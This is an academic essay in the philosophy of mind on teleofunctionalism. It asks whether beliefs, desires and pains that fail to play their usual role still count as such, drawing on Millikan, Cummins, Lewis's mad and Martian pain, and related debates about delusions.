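# Do Malfunctioning Mental States Still Belong to Their Kind? Classifying Beliefs, Goals and Pains by the History of Their Function

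## The question and the concepts it needs

Teleofunctionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of what it is supposed to do, whether or not it does it. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and it is defective only because pumping is its function. If mental states are like that, a belief can fail to do what beliefs are supposed to do and still be a belief. Much of the discussion goes back to the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) argued that thoughts and sentences have functions, as organs and tools do. The view bears on hard cases such as delusions and, now, the internal states of trained neural networks.

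Few people would hesitate to call a diseased heart that cannot pump a heart, or a can opener that will not open cans a can opener. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) uses both examples. A similar question arises for beliefs. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2010) describes Kaipeng, an imaginary convert to Stoicism who sincerely and repeatedly judges that death is not bad, and who finds the arguments for this compelling. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain, and he takes steps to put off his own death, and not only from duty. For the most part he acts and reacts like someone who thinks death is bad, so it is unclear whether he believes that it is not.

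If a thing does not do what its kind does, what makes it one of the kind? Nearly everyone can readily say whether the heart and the can opener belong to their kinds, even if the reason is hard to explain. Kaipeng's case is harder because philosophers disagree about what beliefs are for, nobody can inspect his state directly, and it is far from clear that anything in him is broken.

### Tokens and types, attitudes and contents

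In 1906 the American philosopher C. S. Peirce named the distinction between types and tokens. *Types and Tokens* (Liebesman, 2026) introduces it with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, which are particular inscriptions in particular places, but only two word types, "remember" and "homework". The same distinction applies to mental states. "Pain is common after surgery" is a remark about a type, since no single pain is common after surgery. The ache in one patient's knee this morning is a token.

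When we call something defective, we judge a token by the standard of its type. A radio that can't open cans isn't defective, because radios aren't for opening cans. So if we are wrong about a thing's type, we can also be wrong about whether it has failed.

Each belief or desire belongs to a broad type, set by its attitude, and a narrower type, set by its attitude and content together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual form for reporting such states, "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence giving the content. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and someone else fears or believes it, the content is the same but the attitude differs. Kaipeng's state, if it belongs to any type, belongs to both the broad type *belief* and the narrower type *belief that death is not bad*. Pains do not fit the form so easily,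 because we don't say that someone "pains that P", and the dispute about them is mostly about the broad type.

### Two senses of "function"

In one sense, a thing's function is what it does within a larger system. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave this sense its standard definition. He wanted to describe how scientists explain what a complicated system can do: they break its capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts, much as one explains an assembly line by listing what each worker does and in what order. On his definition, a part *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to some analysis of how *s* manages to do G, when two conditions hold:

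- *x* is able to do F in *s*;
- the analysis adequately explains how *s* can do G, and does so partly by citing *x*'s ability to do F.

Let the system be the circulatory system, G the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, and F pumping. The heart then has the function of pumping, but not of making a thumping noise, because nobody explains circulation by citing the noise. Cummins allows that the noise might have a function in an analysis of some psychological capacity. Functions therefore depend on which capacity the investigator chooses to explain.

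A heart that cannot pump does not meet the first condition, so pumping is not its function in Cummins's sense and it cannot count as failing to perform that function. Cummins explicitly accepts this, holding that whatever has the function of pumping in a system must be capable of pumping there. He notes that people talk differently about designed things, and will say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot prevent them. He sets this usage aside because brains, organisms and societies either have no designer or have none whose intentions would be useful to a scientist.

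In the other sense, a thing's function is what it is *for*. On the leading account of this sense, the selected-effects account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today. Neander (1991) defends this account for biological traits in *Functions as Selected Effects*. Millikan's "proper function" has the same historical form but covers more, including words, tools, learned behaviour and thoughts that nobody has had before.

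Biologists explain zebras' stripes by saying that they deter biting flies. This works because what earlier stripes did explains why later zebras have stripes. If we don't distinguish earlier stripes from later ones, the explanation faces a difficulty that Garson (2024) describes. Deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause.

Cummins had rejected this style of explanation. He argued that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them, and that such explanations work only for artefacts, where somebody put the part there for a reason. Later writers who follow him point to the genes as the real cause. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, reads Cummins himself that way and replies that nothing has a single cause. If a trait helped an ancestor survive, it helped bring about the descendant and the descendant's trait. That reply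 seems right, and it doesn't require a designer.

Millikan does not reject Cummins's notion of function. His notion is used to explain how a system works and hers to explain why a part is there, and a biologist may want both. The two notions differ in how they treat a part that cannot do what it is supposed to do. In Millikan's sense, a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point with a damaged pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when it cannot secrete any. But if a function is simply something a part is disposed to do, a part that lacks the disposition also lacks the function. Some defenders of Cummins reply that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, and others reply that malfunction is just statistically unusual functioning.

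Philosophers often call function in the "what it is for" sense *normative*, which can mislead. Millikan uses the word to mean only that actual things can depart from some measure, as a day's temperature can depart from the average. It does not follow that a thing ought, all things considered, to do what it is for, or that doing so would be good.

### Millikan's puzzle about defective members

Many nouns, such as "thermometer", "kidney", "greeting ritual" and "mating display", group things by function. Millikan calls these groups *function categories*. She observes that any of them can have members that are diseased, malformed or broken, and so cannot perform the function that gives the category its name. This raises the question of what makes such things members of the category.

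An account of why malfunctioning members belong to a category must explain what ties them to the normal ones. Saying that the normal members can do the job and the others belong because of them leaves that tie unexplained. In some categories, moreover, the normal member fails. The typical mating display, for example, may well attract no mate. This is a problem for anyone who equates malfunction with unusual functioning, because failure may be the usual outcome.

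Millikan argues that resembling the working members of a kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for belonging to it. A piece of driftwood may be just like an oar without being one, and scratches that a glacier left on a rock may have exactly the shape of the word "green" without being a token of it. An inventor may also build a can opener on an entirely new principle, so that it resembles no earlier can opener, and it is still a can opener even if it does not work. Millikan challenges those who rely on resemblance to state which present properties an object must share with a working can opener to count as one that does not work. This is hard to do because any list will look arbitrary.

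Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, point out that anatomists do not sort organs by overall shape and do not need to sort them by function either. They use microstructure, connections to other parts and origin in the embryo. The muscle cells of a mammal's heart join at specialised discs found in no other tissue, so an anatomist with a microscope could identify even a severely malformed heart that had never pumped. This answers the puzzle for vertebrate hearts and weakens Millikan's favourite example, but it does not apply to every kind. Amundson and Lauder grant that "heart", applied across vertebrates and molluscs, groups organs by what they do. Can openers have no tissue in common, and nobody has found a tissue or a circuit that marks out beliefs.

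Millikan distinguishes defective members of a category from borderline cases. A borderline case only partly meets the conditions for membership. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. A defective item does belong to the category, which is why there is a standard for it to fall short of. This is Millikan's reply to anyone who tries to reduce the puzzle by saying that defective items count as members only if we loosen the rules.

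The difference matters for Kaipeng, whom Schwitzgebel considers a borderline case. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and reason in certain ways. Kaipeng has only some of these dispositions, so a careful speaker will neither say that he believes death is not bad nor deny it. Similarly, a careful speaker who is asked whether a man of five feet eleven is tall will just give his height. Schwitzgebel expects the same result from rival theories, including those that bring in evolutionary history, because the role that each assigns to belief can be partly filled.

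If Kaipeng's state is a borderline case of belief, we can only describe his dispositions in more detail, and nothing need have gone wrong. If it is a defective belief, we have to explain what the belief was for and what stopped it from doing that. His behaviour can't settle which account is right, because it is the same on both. Millikan, who holds the historical view, accepts that there are some borderline cases, but she attributes them to a partial failure in whatever produced the item. On her view, an item's own inability to perform its function never makes its membership in its kind doubtful.

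### Still a belief, and a belief about what?

Every case of this sort raises the question of whether the state is still a belief or a goal at all and, if so, what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between what makes a state represent anything and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Most of the literature addresses the second question. Whether a state is still a belief is a narrower question than whether it represents anything, because some states, such as daydreams, represent things without being beliefs.

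The Encyclopedia's example of Joan raises only the question of content. Joan glimpses a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Nobody doubts that she has a belief, and the belief is false. But it is false only if it is about a cat, and a theory has to explain why it is. If a state represents whatever causes it, then Joan's state, which was caused by a fox, is about cats or small foxes, and she has made no mistake. Kaipeng, by contrast, can tell anyone who asks what the content is, but it is unclear whether he holds it as a belief.

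In Millikan's theory, functions help answer both questions. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on her work that a desire's function is to get other mechanisms to bring about a certain state of affairs, which is the desire's content. A belief can serve many ends, but it helps the mechanisms that use it, in the way such states historically did, only if it corresponds to how things are. Its content is the state of affairs it must correspond to.

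It follows that an unfulfilled desire is still a desire and a false belief still a belief, but not that either has malfunctioned. Misrepresentation occurs when a state presents things as they are not, and it can happen even when every mechanism is working properly, as may have been the case when Joan saw the fox. A belief can also be true even though something went wrong in forming it. Ryder and colleagues mention a person who infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, where he happens to be.

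A judge of a defective state has to keep these matters apart, and the order of work is roughly this:

1. Choose a theory of the kind. If beliefs are whatever plays a certain causal role now, a state that does not play it is at best a borderline belief, and history is beside the point.
2. Find the function of the state, which for a new thought means looking at the mechanism that produced it.
3. Fix the type without using the function to do so, because the selected-effects account defines a thing's function by what earlier things *of its type* did.
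4. Decide whether this token belongs to the type, in spite of what it cannot do.
5. Diagnose the failure: a fault in the state itself, unsuitable conditions around a sound state, or a plain falsehood with nothing out of order.

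## Choosing what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain

A theory of a mental kind has to specify which facts make a state a member of that kind. Philosophers have proposed three sets of facts: what the state itself does in its owner, what states of the same physical type usually do in creatures like its owner, and what such states did in the owner's ancestors. All three proposals classify a healthy creature's states the same way, so ordinary cases can't decide between them, but their classifications differ when a state stops doing what it normally does.

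### Three tests

Each proposal needs a description of that work, which philosophers call the kind's causal role. Roughly, injury causes pain, which distresses a person and makes her wince, groan and try to get away. A desire moves her to do whatever she believes would bring about what she wants. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) list four features of belief in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*: a belief responds more or less to evidence, fits more or less with other beliefs, guides action and causes suitable feelings.

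Write K for the kind, R for its role and *s* for a state of some creature *x*. The tests are then:

- **Token-role test:** *s* is a K if and only if *s* itself plays R in *x*.
- **Population test:** *s* is a K if and only if *s* belongs to a physical type whose tokens normally, in the statistical sense, play R in the appropriate population for *x*.
- **Historical test:** *s* is a K if and only if *s* has the function of playing R, which means, very roughly, that selection favoured earlier states of its type because they played R.

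Now suppose *s* does not play R at all. It is not a K on the token-role test, whatever else is true of it. It is still a K on the population test if states of its physical type play R in nearly everyone else. It is a K on the historical test if it has the right ancestry, no matter how few of its contemporaries still play R.

The token-role test is the most familiar form of functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in a cognitive system, whatever it is made of. Schwitzgebel's account of belief as a cluster of dispositions classifies states in the same way. The population test is also a kind of causal-role functionalism, because it depends only on causes and effects and not on selection, so only the historical test is teleofunctionalist.

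For beliefs, the historical test also needs an account of what selection favoured. Miyazono and Bortolotti borrow one from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described a belief as a "map of neighbouring space by which we steer". On this account, beliefs are for representing the world more or less accurately and for guiding action. Miyazono and Bortolotti use the account as a placeholder and admit that it is probably too simple, since some beliefs may have helped our ancestors for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

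Miyazono and Bortolotti argue that a familiar argument for the token-role test is invalid. The argument is that creatures with brains quite unlike ours can have beliefs, so beliefs seem to share only their role, and a state without that role can't be a belief. They reply that a theory can allow beliefs or pains made of different stuff and also allow some that lack the usual role, and one well-known theory of pain does both.

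### Lewis's madman and Martian

The American philosopher David Lewis set out that theory in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), using two imaginary characters. The madman is human and feels pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. His pain helps him concentrate on mathematics. When it is intense, he doesn't groan or writhe, but crosses his legs and snaps his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent it or get rid of it. The Martian feels pain when we would and reacts as we would, so if you pinch him, he groans and tries to stop you. But his mind is hydraulic and has no neurons, and when he is in pain, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

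Lewis thought that both characters were possible and that a theory of pain had to allow for both. On the identity theory, pain is a certain brain state (philosophers' stock example is the firing of C-fibres), so the madman counts as being in pain but the Martian doesn't. The token-role test gives the opposite result, counting only the Martian as in pain.

There may be real cases like the madman's. Miyazono suggests in *Delusions as Malfunctioning Beliefs* that people with pain asymbolia, who report pain but don't seem to mind it, have pains that don't play the role of pain, and that addicts have desires that don't play the role of desire.

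Lewis's solution has two steps, which Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out:

1. A state S is pain *for a population* if and only if, with few exceptions, whenever a member of the population is in S, its being in S has the causes and effects that make up the pain role.
2. An individual is in pain if and only if it is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.

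C-fibre firing is pain for humans. The madman's C-fibres are firing, so he is in pain, whatever effects the firing has on him. Inflated foot cavities are pain for Martians, so the Martian, whose foot cavities are inflated, is also in pain.

Much depends on which population counts as "appropriate". Lewis gave four considerations in favour of judging an individual by a given population: it is our own population, the individual belongs to it, the individual is typical of it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. He gave no formula for weighing them. Alward gives them equal weight and counts how many favour each population.

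| Individual | Population | Considerations in favour | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martian | Martians | belongs, typical, natural kind | 3 |
| Martian | Humans | our own, natural kind | 2 |
| Madman | Humans | our own, belongs, natural kind | 3 |
| Madman | Mad humans | belongs, typical | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Martians | belongs, natural kind | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Humans | our own, natural kind | 2 |
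| Mad Martian | Mad Martians | belongs, typical | 2 |

Lewis wanted to say that a mad Martian, whose inflated cavities do not play the pain role, is also in pain, but his criteria for choosing which population to judge it by produce a three-way tie. Giving less weight to two criteria, that the population is our own and that the individual is typical of it, would break the tie. But Alward finds that these two then have to be ranked against each other, and that different cases require opposite rankings. A thinking robot should be judged by robots of similar design, which are not a natural kind, so being typical has to count for more. But suppose that humans belong to a larger genus in which C-fibre firing usually does what it does in the madman. To judge the madman by humans rather than by the genus, we have to give more weight to the population being our own.

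Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond saving. That seems too quick. As Elliott points out in *Of Mice and Madmen*, Lewis seems to have accepted that there is sometimes no fact about which population is appropriate, and a mad Martian is a good candidate for such a case.

Lewis applied the same idea to beliefs and desires. He had once asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes and wants. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called this framing "unduly individualistic". It would be right if Karl were one of a kind, but if he is human, facts about other humans matter too.

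### What an epidemic does to the verdicts

Suppose 1,000 creatures of one alien species all have a type of brain state called N. In 990 of them, N plays the pain role, since injury causes N and N makes them cry out and pull away. The other ten are like Lewis's madman. Exertion causes N in them, and N makes them lie down and rest, so it plays the role of tiredness. Then a virus rewires 690 of the 990 to be like the ten, but does not affect the ten. N now plays the pain role in only 300 creatures and the tiredness role in 700.

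Suppose that all 1,000 are in state N at some moment before the epidemic and again at some moment after it. If we judge them by their species, the tests give these results:

| Test | In pain before | In pain after | The original ten | The 300 the virus spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-role | 990 | 300 | not in pain at either time | in pain both times |
| Population | 1,000 | 0 | in pain, then not | in pain, then not |
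| Historical | 1,000 | 1,000 | in pain both times | in pain both times |

Before the epidemic, N plays the pain role in 99 per cent of the species, which satisfies Lewis's "with few exceptions". Afterwards the figure is 30 per cent, which does not. So the ten have stopped being in pain because their neighbours fell ill, although nothing about the ten themselves has changed. The result for the 300 is even worse. They are injured and screaming, but by the population test they are no longer in pain, and if a bare majority is enough to settle what N is, they are tired. Lewis could try treating the 300 as a population of their own, but on Alward's way of counting that only produces a tie with the species.

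Lewis also cannot say that only the label has changed and the creatures feel just as they did. In the closing section of his paper, he says that having pain and feeling pain are the same, so a theory of which states are pains is also a theory of how those states feel. His *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) addresses critics who think this leaves out the feeling itself. He replies that they are talking about pain and aspects of its role, which includes making its owner judge that she is in pain. He therefore has to accept that the virus changed how the ten feel without affecting them in any way.

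On the historical test, N is pain because it made injured creatures in earlier generations protect themselves, and those that did so left more descendants. The virus can't change that history. N could acquire a new function in later generations if selection came to favour it for making creatures rest, but a change in the numbers is not enough. The token-role test also classifies the ten the same way throughout, but only because it never counts them as in pain. Anyone who thinks mad pain is impossible can therefore keep that test despite the epidemic case.

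Miyazono uses this kind of objection to choose between theories of belief. He wants a theory that allows that delusions could be beliefs even if they don't behave like beliefs. Lewis's statistical theory, extended to belief, would allow this, but Miyazono rejects it because it would have absurd consequences if the statistics changed greatly. He adopts the historical test instead.

Lewis has a defence, because his populations are larger than the example assumes. Elliott notes that they include past and future members of the species, as well as its members in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could have gone that differ little from what happened. If 100 healthy generations of 1,000 creatures each came before the virus, then with one sick generation added, N plays the pain role in 99,300 of 101,000 creatures, or about 98 per cent, so it is still pain.

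But if the virus persists for 900 generations, the figure falls to 369,000 out of a million, or about 37 per cent. Since the future counts too, N was then never pain, even in the healthy creatures that lived before the virus, so whether they hurt depended on how long the disease lasted after their deaths.

Including other possible worlds in the population might help, since the virus never appears in many of them. Elliott argues for including them on the grounds that if an evil scientist on a remote island had cloned one eccentric man a dozen times, that should make no difference to what anybody else is feeling. Lewis, however, let the population extend into other worlds only as far as "does not make the actual majority exceptional", so healthy worlds cannot override a sick majority in this one. Elliott would relax that limit. The population test could then handle the epidemic case, but it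 would need a rule for which worlds are near enough to count.

Elliott uses six mice to illustrate a difficulty with large populations. Each mouse has five neurons, each of sort *a* or *b*, and the six mice cover every mixture from all *a* to all *b*. The three with mostly *a* neurons behave one way and the three with mostly *b* neurons another, so it is natural to assign each group its own mental state. But if "few exceptions" allows one exception, we can swap one mouse from each group and both groups will still fit their roles well enough. Any of the six can be swapped like this, so there is no fact about which state any of them is in. In a population of billions, moving one individual affects the fit even less.

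Elliott doesn't think this refutes functionalism. One remedy is to prefer more natural physical types over gerrymandered ones. The historical test also refers to types of state, so it too needs a principled way of deciding which states belong to the same type.

### Putting purpose back into functionalism

The historical test can handle the epidemic, but its defenders also have more general arguments. In *Panglossian Functionalism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sober (1985) argues that several standard objections to functionalism arise from a poor choice of the notion of function. Early functionalists took their notion from Turing machines, where a state is just an entry in a program that specifies, for each input, what output to produce and which state to enter next. Sober argues that the objections lose their force if functionalists use the biologist's notion, on which a function is a purpose.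 Part of the paper was later published as "Putting the Function Back into Functionalism".

The American philosopher William Lycan developed the idea in his book *Consciousness* (1987). He discusses Ian Hinckfuss's example of a pail of water standing in the sun. So much happens in the water at the microscopic scale that, for a moment, its parts might by chance go through the same pattern of states as a human mind. If the pattern were enough, the pail would briefly have a mind. Requiring the states to have purposes as well rules this out, because nothing in the pail has a purpose.

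Sober gives functionalists a better notion of function, but he doubts that function determines what every psychological state is. In the same paper, he warns against the influence of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who saw a purpose in everything. He blames this influence for the idea, among others, that psychological states owe their identity to their functions.

Miyazono and Bortolotti list three reasons why Lycan, Sober and Kim Sterelny hold the historical view. The view handles some counterexamples to the token-role test, has better prospects of explaining consciousness, and fits psychologists' use of functional analysis. The third is a weak argument for the historical view, because functional analysis as Cummins described it does not mention ancestors.

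In the blog post *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, Piccinini reports an answer to Cummins that Lycan gave in conversation. Lycan complains that causal versions of functionalism don't specify which of a state's countless causes and effects matter. Cummins does specify them, but only relative to what an investigator wants to explain, and Lycan thinks this makes functions unreal. Lycan added, "I seem to have won," since he knew of no other formulation that was still viable.

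Eric Thomson objected in the comments that biologists discover what an enzyme does by studying the cell, without evolutionary biology, and that they can sensibly narrow down its effects. He is right about how biologists work, and their findings are real even though they choose what to study. But the historical test is meant to determine whether an enzyme that contributes nothing to a cell is a broken enzyme of the same kind, and knowing what a working enzyme contributes doesn't settle that.

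Millikan argues that even a theory of present dispositions has to refer to history. A desk lamp is disposed to give light when someone presses the switch, but not when it is unplugged or under water. A mouse called Amos is disposed to get away from cats, but not if he is short of oxygen or has just swallowed cyanide. So we always describe such dispositions with "normal conditions" in mind, and Millikan asks what these could be.

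Normal conditions can't be defined as the conditions in which Amos works properly, since proper working is what has to be explained. They can't be average conditions either. Across the universe the average is nearly empty space close to absolute zero, and on Earth being under water is normal for a shark but fatal for a mouse. Using the average conditions for mice also fails, because if somebody threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, his main disposition under "normal conditions" would presumably be to explode. The epidemic exposed the same weakness in the population test, where the result for Amos also depended on what happened to other creatures.

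Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which mice actually found themselves when their dispositions helped them to survive. If normal conditions were instead the ones in which Amos would do best, they would include a world without cats, a drug in his water that stops ageing and, if he is diabetic, someone to give him insulin. History also explains why mice are the right comparison, because Amos is a mouse only if he was born of mice.

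The argument is strong against anyone who uses "normal conditions" without explaining the phrase, but it does not by itself establish the historical test. A causal-role functionalist could use history to determine which conditions are normal and still require the state to play its role in those conditions. The functionalist could then account for Amos when he is asleep or under water, but would still have to deny that the madman is in pain, because the madman's state plays the wrong role even in normal conditions. Only someone who thinks that the madman is in pain, or that a belief can be as broken as a diseased heart, has a reason to use history to determine the state's kind as well.

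### Replies on behalf of causal roles

Miyazono later defended his view in a book, *Delusions and Beliefs* (2019). He preferred the historical test partly because it could count delusions as beliefs even when they lack the typical role of beliefs, which he thought causal-role functionalism could not do. Atkinson (2022) replies in *Beliefs, delusions, and dry-functionalism* that causal-role functionalism can do this too.

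One way to make room for odd beliefs is to require only a small core of the typical role, so that a state can lack most of what beliefs usually do and still be a belief. Another is Lewis's population test, which also works with causes and effects and admits tokens that don't play the role. Atkinson seems right that making room for odd beliefs isn't enough to decide the matter. Both approaches also have problems. The first excludes any state that performs none of the core role, however small the core, whereas a heart that doesn't pump at all is still a heart. The population test admits even that state, but it has to deal with the epidemic.

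Critics also ask how anyone could identify a belief that has no effects, since we find out what people believe from what they say and do. Miyazono and Bortolotti answer with a comparison they take from Sober. We usually learn a room's temperature from a thermometer. If the thermometer is broken, we may not know the temperature, but nobody concludes that a room's temperature consists in its effect on thermometers. In the same way, a belief could exist without the effects by which we usually detect it.

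This shows that trouble detecting a belief doesn't prove that it is absent, but such beliefs are still hard to accept. Imagine a woman who supposedly believes that her train leaves at noon. She says that it leaves at six, plans her day around six and is surprised to see it go at noon, and nothing she has read or heard about trains put her in this state. It is harder to accept that she has this belief than that the madman is in pain. Lewis tells us that the madman feels pain, so we can recognize his state by that feeling even when everything else about it is strange, but there is no such feeling of believing that a train leaves at noon.

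The thermometer comparison also works partly because there are other ways to measure a room's temperature. Someone who thinks the woman has the belief needs another way to detect it. The historical test offers one, at least in principle, which is to find out which mechanisms produced her state, which ones use it, and what those mechanisms did that led selection to favour them.

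## Finding the function of an individual mental state

The historical test classifies a state as a belief by what selection favoured in the past, so it has trouble with a belief that nobody has held before. Godfrey-Smith raised this difficulty in *Misinformation*, using the experience of looking at Jackson Pollock's painting *Blue Poles*. Eyes have a function because earlier eyes picked up information from light, which helped their owners leave descendants with eyes. An experience of *Blue Poles* has no such history. It may benefit the viewer, but that benefit will not lead, through natural selection, to more experiences of *Blue Poles* in later generations.

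Suppose Nadia looks out of her window one morning and comes to believe that there is a heron on next door's trampoline. Natural selection favoured the mechanisms with which she sees and forms beliefs, but it can't have favoured this belief, which she has only just formed. Historical theorists have two ways of giving it a function. Millikan derives the function of a new state from the mechanism that made it. Others, including the philosophers Fred Dretske, David Papineau and Justin Garson, look for selection within a single life, such as learning.

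### Millikan's definition

Millikan gives a short version of her definition, which she calls extremely rough (the full one takes up two chapters of her 1984 book). An item has the proper function of doing F if it satisfies either of two clauses:

- Copying: the item is a reproduction of earlier items, for instance a copy of a copy. Those items did F, partly because of properties that they passed on to it, and it exists because they did F.
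- Production: an earlier device made the item. In its circumstances that device had F as a proper function, and it normally gets F done by making something like this item.

A heart has its function under the copying clause. It counts as a copy because the genes behind it are copies of the genes behind earlier hearts. Those hearts must have pumped, so a new organ that could do something useful does not yet have that function. Thumping is not a function of the heart because it does not explain why there are hearts now. The clause does not require that earlier items usually succeeded. The function of sperm is to fertilise ova, although they very rarely find one, as Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*.

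The production clause isn't circular, even though it mentions proper functions in defining them. A device may get its function from whatever made it, and its maker may have got its own function the same way, but the chain has to start with something that has its function by copying. Millikan calls functions that come from copying *direct* and functions that come from a maker *derived*.

Millikan's standard example is the chameleon, which Kingsbury works through in detail in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*. The chameleon's pigment-changing mechanism has the direct function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, and so of hiding it from predators. (Real chameleons also change colour to signal to one another, but the example doesn't depend on that.) When the chameleon climbs onto a surface with green and brown blotches, the mechanism has the more specific function of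 producing that pattern, which Millikan calls an *adapted* function. The blotched skin inherits the mechanism's further function, so it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon, even if no chameleon has ever shown exactly that pattern.

Suppose the mechanism malfunctions and puts green and brown blotches on a chameleon sitting on grey rock, so that its skin can't hide it. Millikan thinks it important that an item can have a derived function even if it lacks the structure it needs, which can happen when the device that makes it works in poor conditions. But her short definition supports this only on a generous reading. On grey rock, the mechanism normally hides the animal by making grey skin. The blotches are also a skin pattern, but the wrong one. The short definition doesn't specify how much likeness the production clause requires, so it doesn't settle how badly made an item can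 be and still have a derived function.

### A new belief and a new desire

Nadia's belief is like a new skin pattern. To find its function we need to know what made it and what uses it. The producer takes in cues, such as light from the garden, and makes the belief. The consumers of beliefs are the mechanisms that draw inferences and set off behaviour. Artiga defines the relation more exactly. P and C are producer and consumer of a state R when:

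- P has the function of helping C by making R when some state of affairs S obtains;
- C has the function of bringing about some effect, and the least detailed explanation of how C has done so in the past mentions S.

The historically normal conditions are those that the least detailed explanation has to include. Kingsbury's example is the heart. An explanation of how hearts have pumped has to include their structure, a circuit of blood vessels, and the electrical impulses that stimulate the heart, but not the source of those impulses.

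Nadia's belief-forming mechanisms have the direct function of making beliefs that correspond to the world, so that the consumers of those beliefs can perform their own functions. When there is a heron on the trampoline, the mechanisms have the adapted function of making the belief that there is a heron on the trampoline. That belief has derived functions. Two that Kingsbury quotes from Millikan are to take part in inferences that help fulfil desires and to take part in inferences that yield other beliefs. If Nadia would like to see a heron up close, her belief should help get her to the fence. It should also lead her to conclude that the goldfish next door are in danger.

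Kingsbury points out that this is only part of an answer, because it doesn't explain why the mechanisms should make precisely *that* belief when there is a heron on the trampoline, if nobody has ever had it before. Millikan replies by appealing to a rule that pairs representations with states of affairs. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the angle of the dance. The rule that led earlier bees to nectar also determines where a dance at a new angle should send them. Beliefs are systematic in the same way. Nadia's belief is related to the belief that there is a heron on the shed much as the two states of affairs are related to each other. The relevant rule is the one by which beliefs corresponded to the world when their consumers succeeded in the past, and it covers many beliefs that nobody has held yet.

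The rule also explains why a belief isn't about everything its consumers need. Beavers slap the water with their tails when there is danger, and other beavers flee. Fleeing requires oxygen too, but Ryder and colleagues explain that a slap means danger and not oxygen because the time and place of slaps vary with danger.

Nadia also wants to photograph the heron, and this desire is as new as her belief. The mechanisms that form desires have the function of producing states that lead to action, and the action should bring about whatever state of affairs the rule pairs with each desire. The consumers of desires are again the mechanisms for inference and behaviour, which combine this desire with her beliefs about where she left her phone. The desire's derived function is to get the heron photographed. While she is looking for the phone, the heron flies away and never comes back. The desire will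 never fulfil its function, but it still had that function, just as a chameleon's skin still has the function of hiding the chameleon when a hawk sees it anyway.

The function of a desire is harder to identify when the desire could not have helped to satisfy itself. If Nadia wants it to stop raining, she can't do anything to stop it, and no such desire has ever stopped the rain. Kingsbury again appeals to the rule that pairs desires with states of affairs. Selection favoured this rule because many desires did bring about the states it pairs them with, and the rule also applies to desires that can't.

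That explains what Nadia's desire is about, but it is less clear that it gives the desire the function of stopping the rain. The production clause requires a device that normally performs that function by making such items, and nothing in anybody's head normally stops rain. The clause fits only if we describe the function more generally, as bringing about whatever state of affairs the rule pairs with the desire. The desire then has a function it has no chance of performing, just as a sperm does when no ovum is in reach.

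The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan had found the function of a desire by first looking at what the desire is for. If so, she could hardly use the function to explain what the desire is for. Kingsbury replies that this confuses how we discover a function with what makes it the function. Nobody has a detailed record of how minds evolved, so we look at what a state does now and how that seems to help, then form a hypothesis about which of these effects explain why such states exist. We have to do the same for most organs.

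A more practical worry is that a brain may not contain separate producers and consumers. According to Ryder and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith later raised this doubt when discussing research on the internal maps rats use to navigate, which suggests that these maps have no reader separate from the maps themselves. Millikan accepts that there need be no separate reader and that producers and consumers can share components. This concession seems reasonable, but it means that "consumer" refers to a job rather than a place in the brain, so we can't find one from anatomy alone.

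### Neander's account

Neander's selected-effects account is narrower than Millikan's. Under her 1991 definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. (Inclusive fitness includes the effects of helping relatives as well as an organism's own offspring.) Nadia's visual system therefore has functions but her belief does not, because no genotype is responsible specifically for beliefs about herons on trampolines.

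Neander presents her account as an analysis of what biologists mean by "function", a concept she makes more precise using biological theory. Millikan calls Neander's defence of the historical view "brilliant", but thinks analysing concepts is a confused project. Millikan's own definition is theoretical, like a chemist's statement that water is H₂O. It is meant to describe what the things we say have functions have in common, whatever people have in mind when they say so.

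The two approaches need different replies to a standard objection. William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, before anyone knew of natural selection, so it seems that "function" can't mean an effect that selection favoured. Millikan can reply that people could recognise functions without knowing about selection, just as they recognised water before they knew any chemistry. Neander's analysis also withstands the objection if it describes what biologists mean by "function" now, rather than what Harvey meant.

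Millikan's approach is harder to support for mental states, though. Biologists have no settled usage about the function of a belief that somebody formed this morning, so we can't appeal to their usage to confirm that it has one. Millikan accepts that the ultimate defence of her definition must be its usefulness in building theories.

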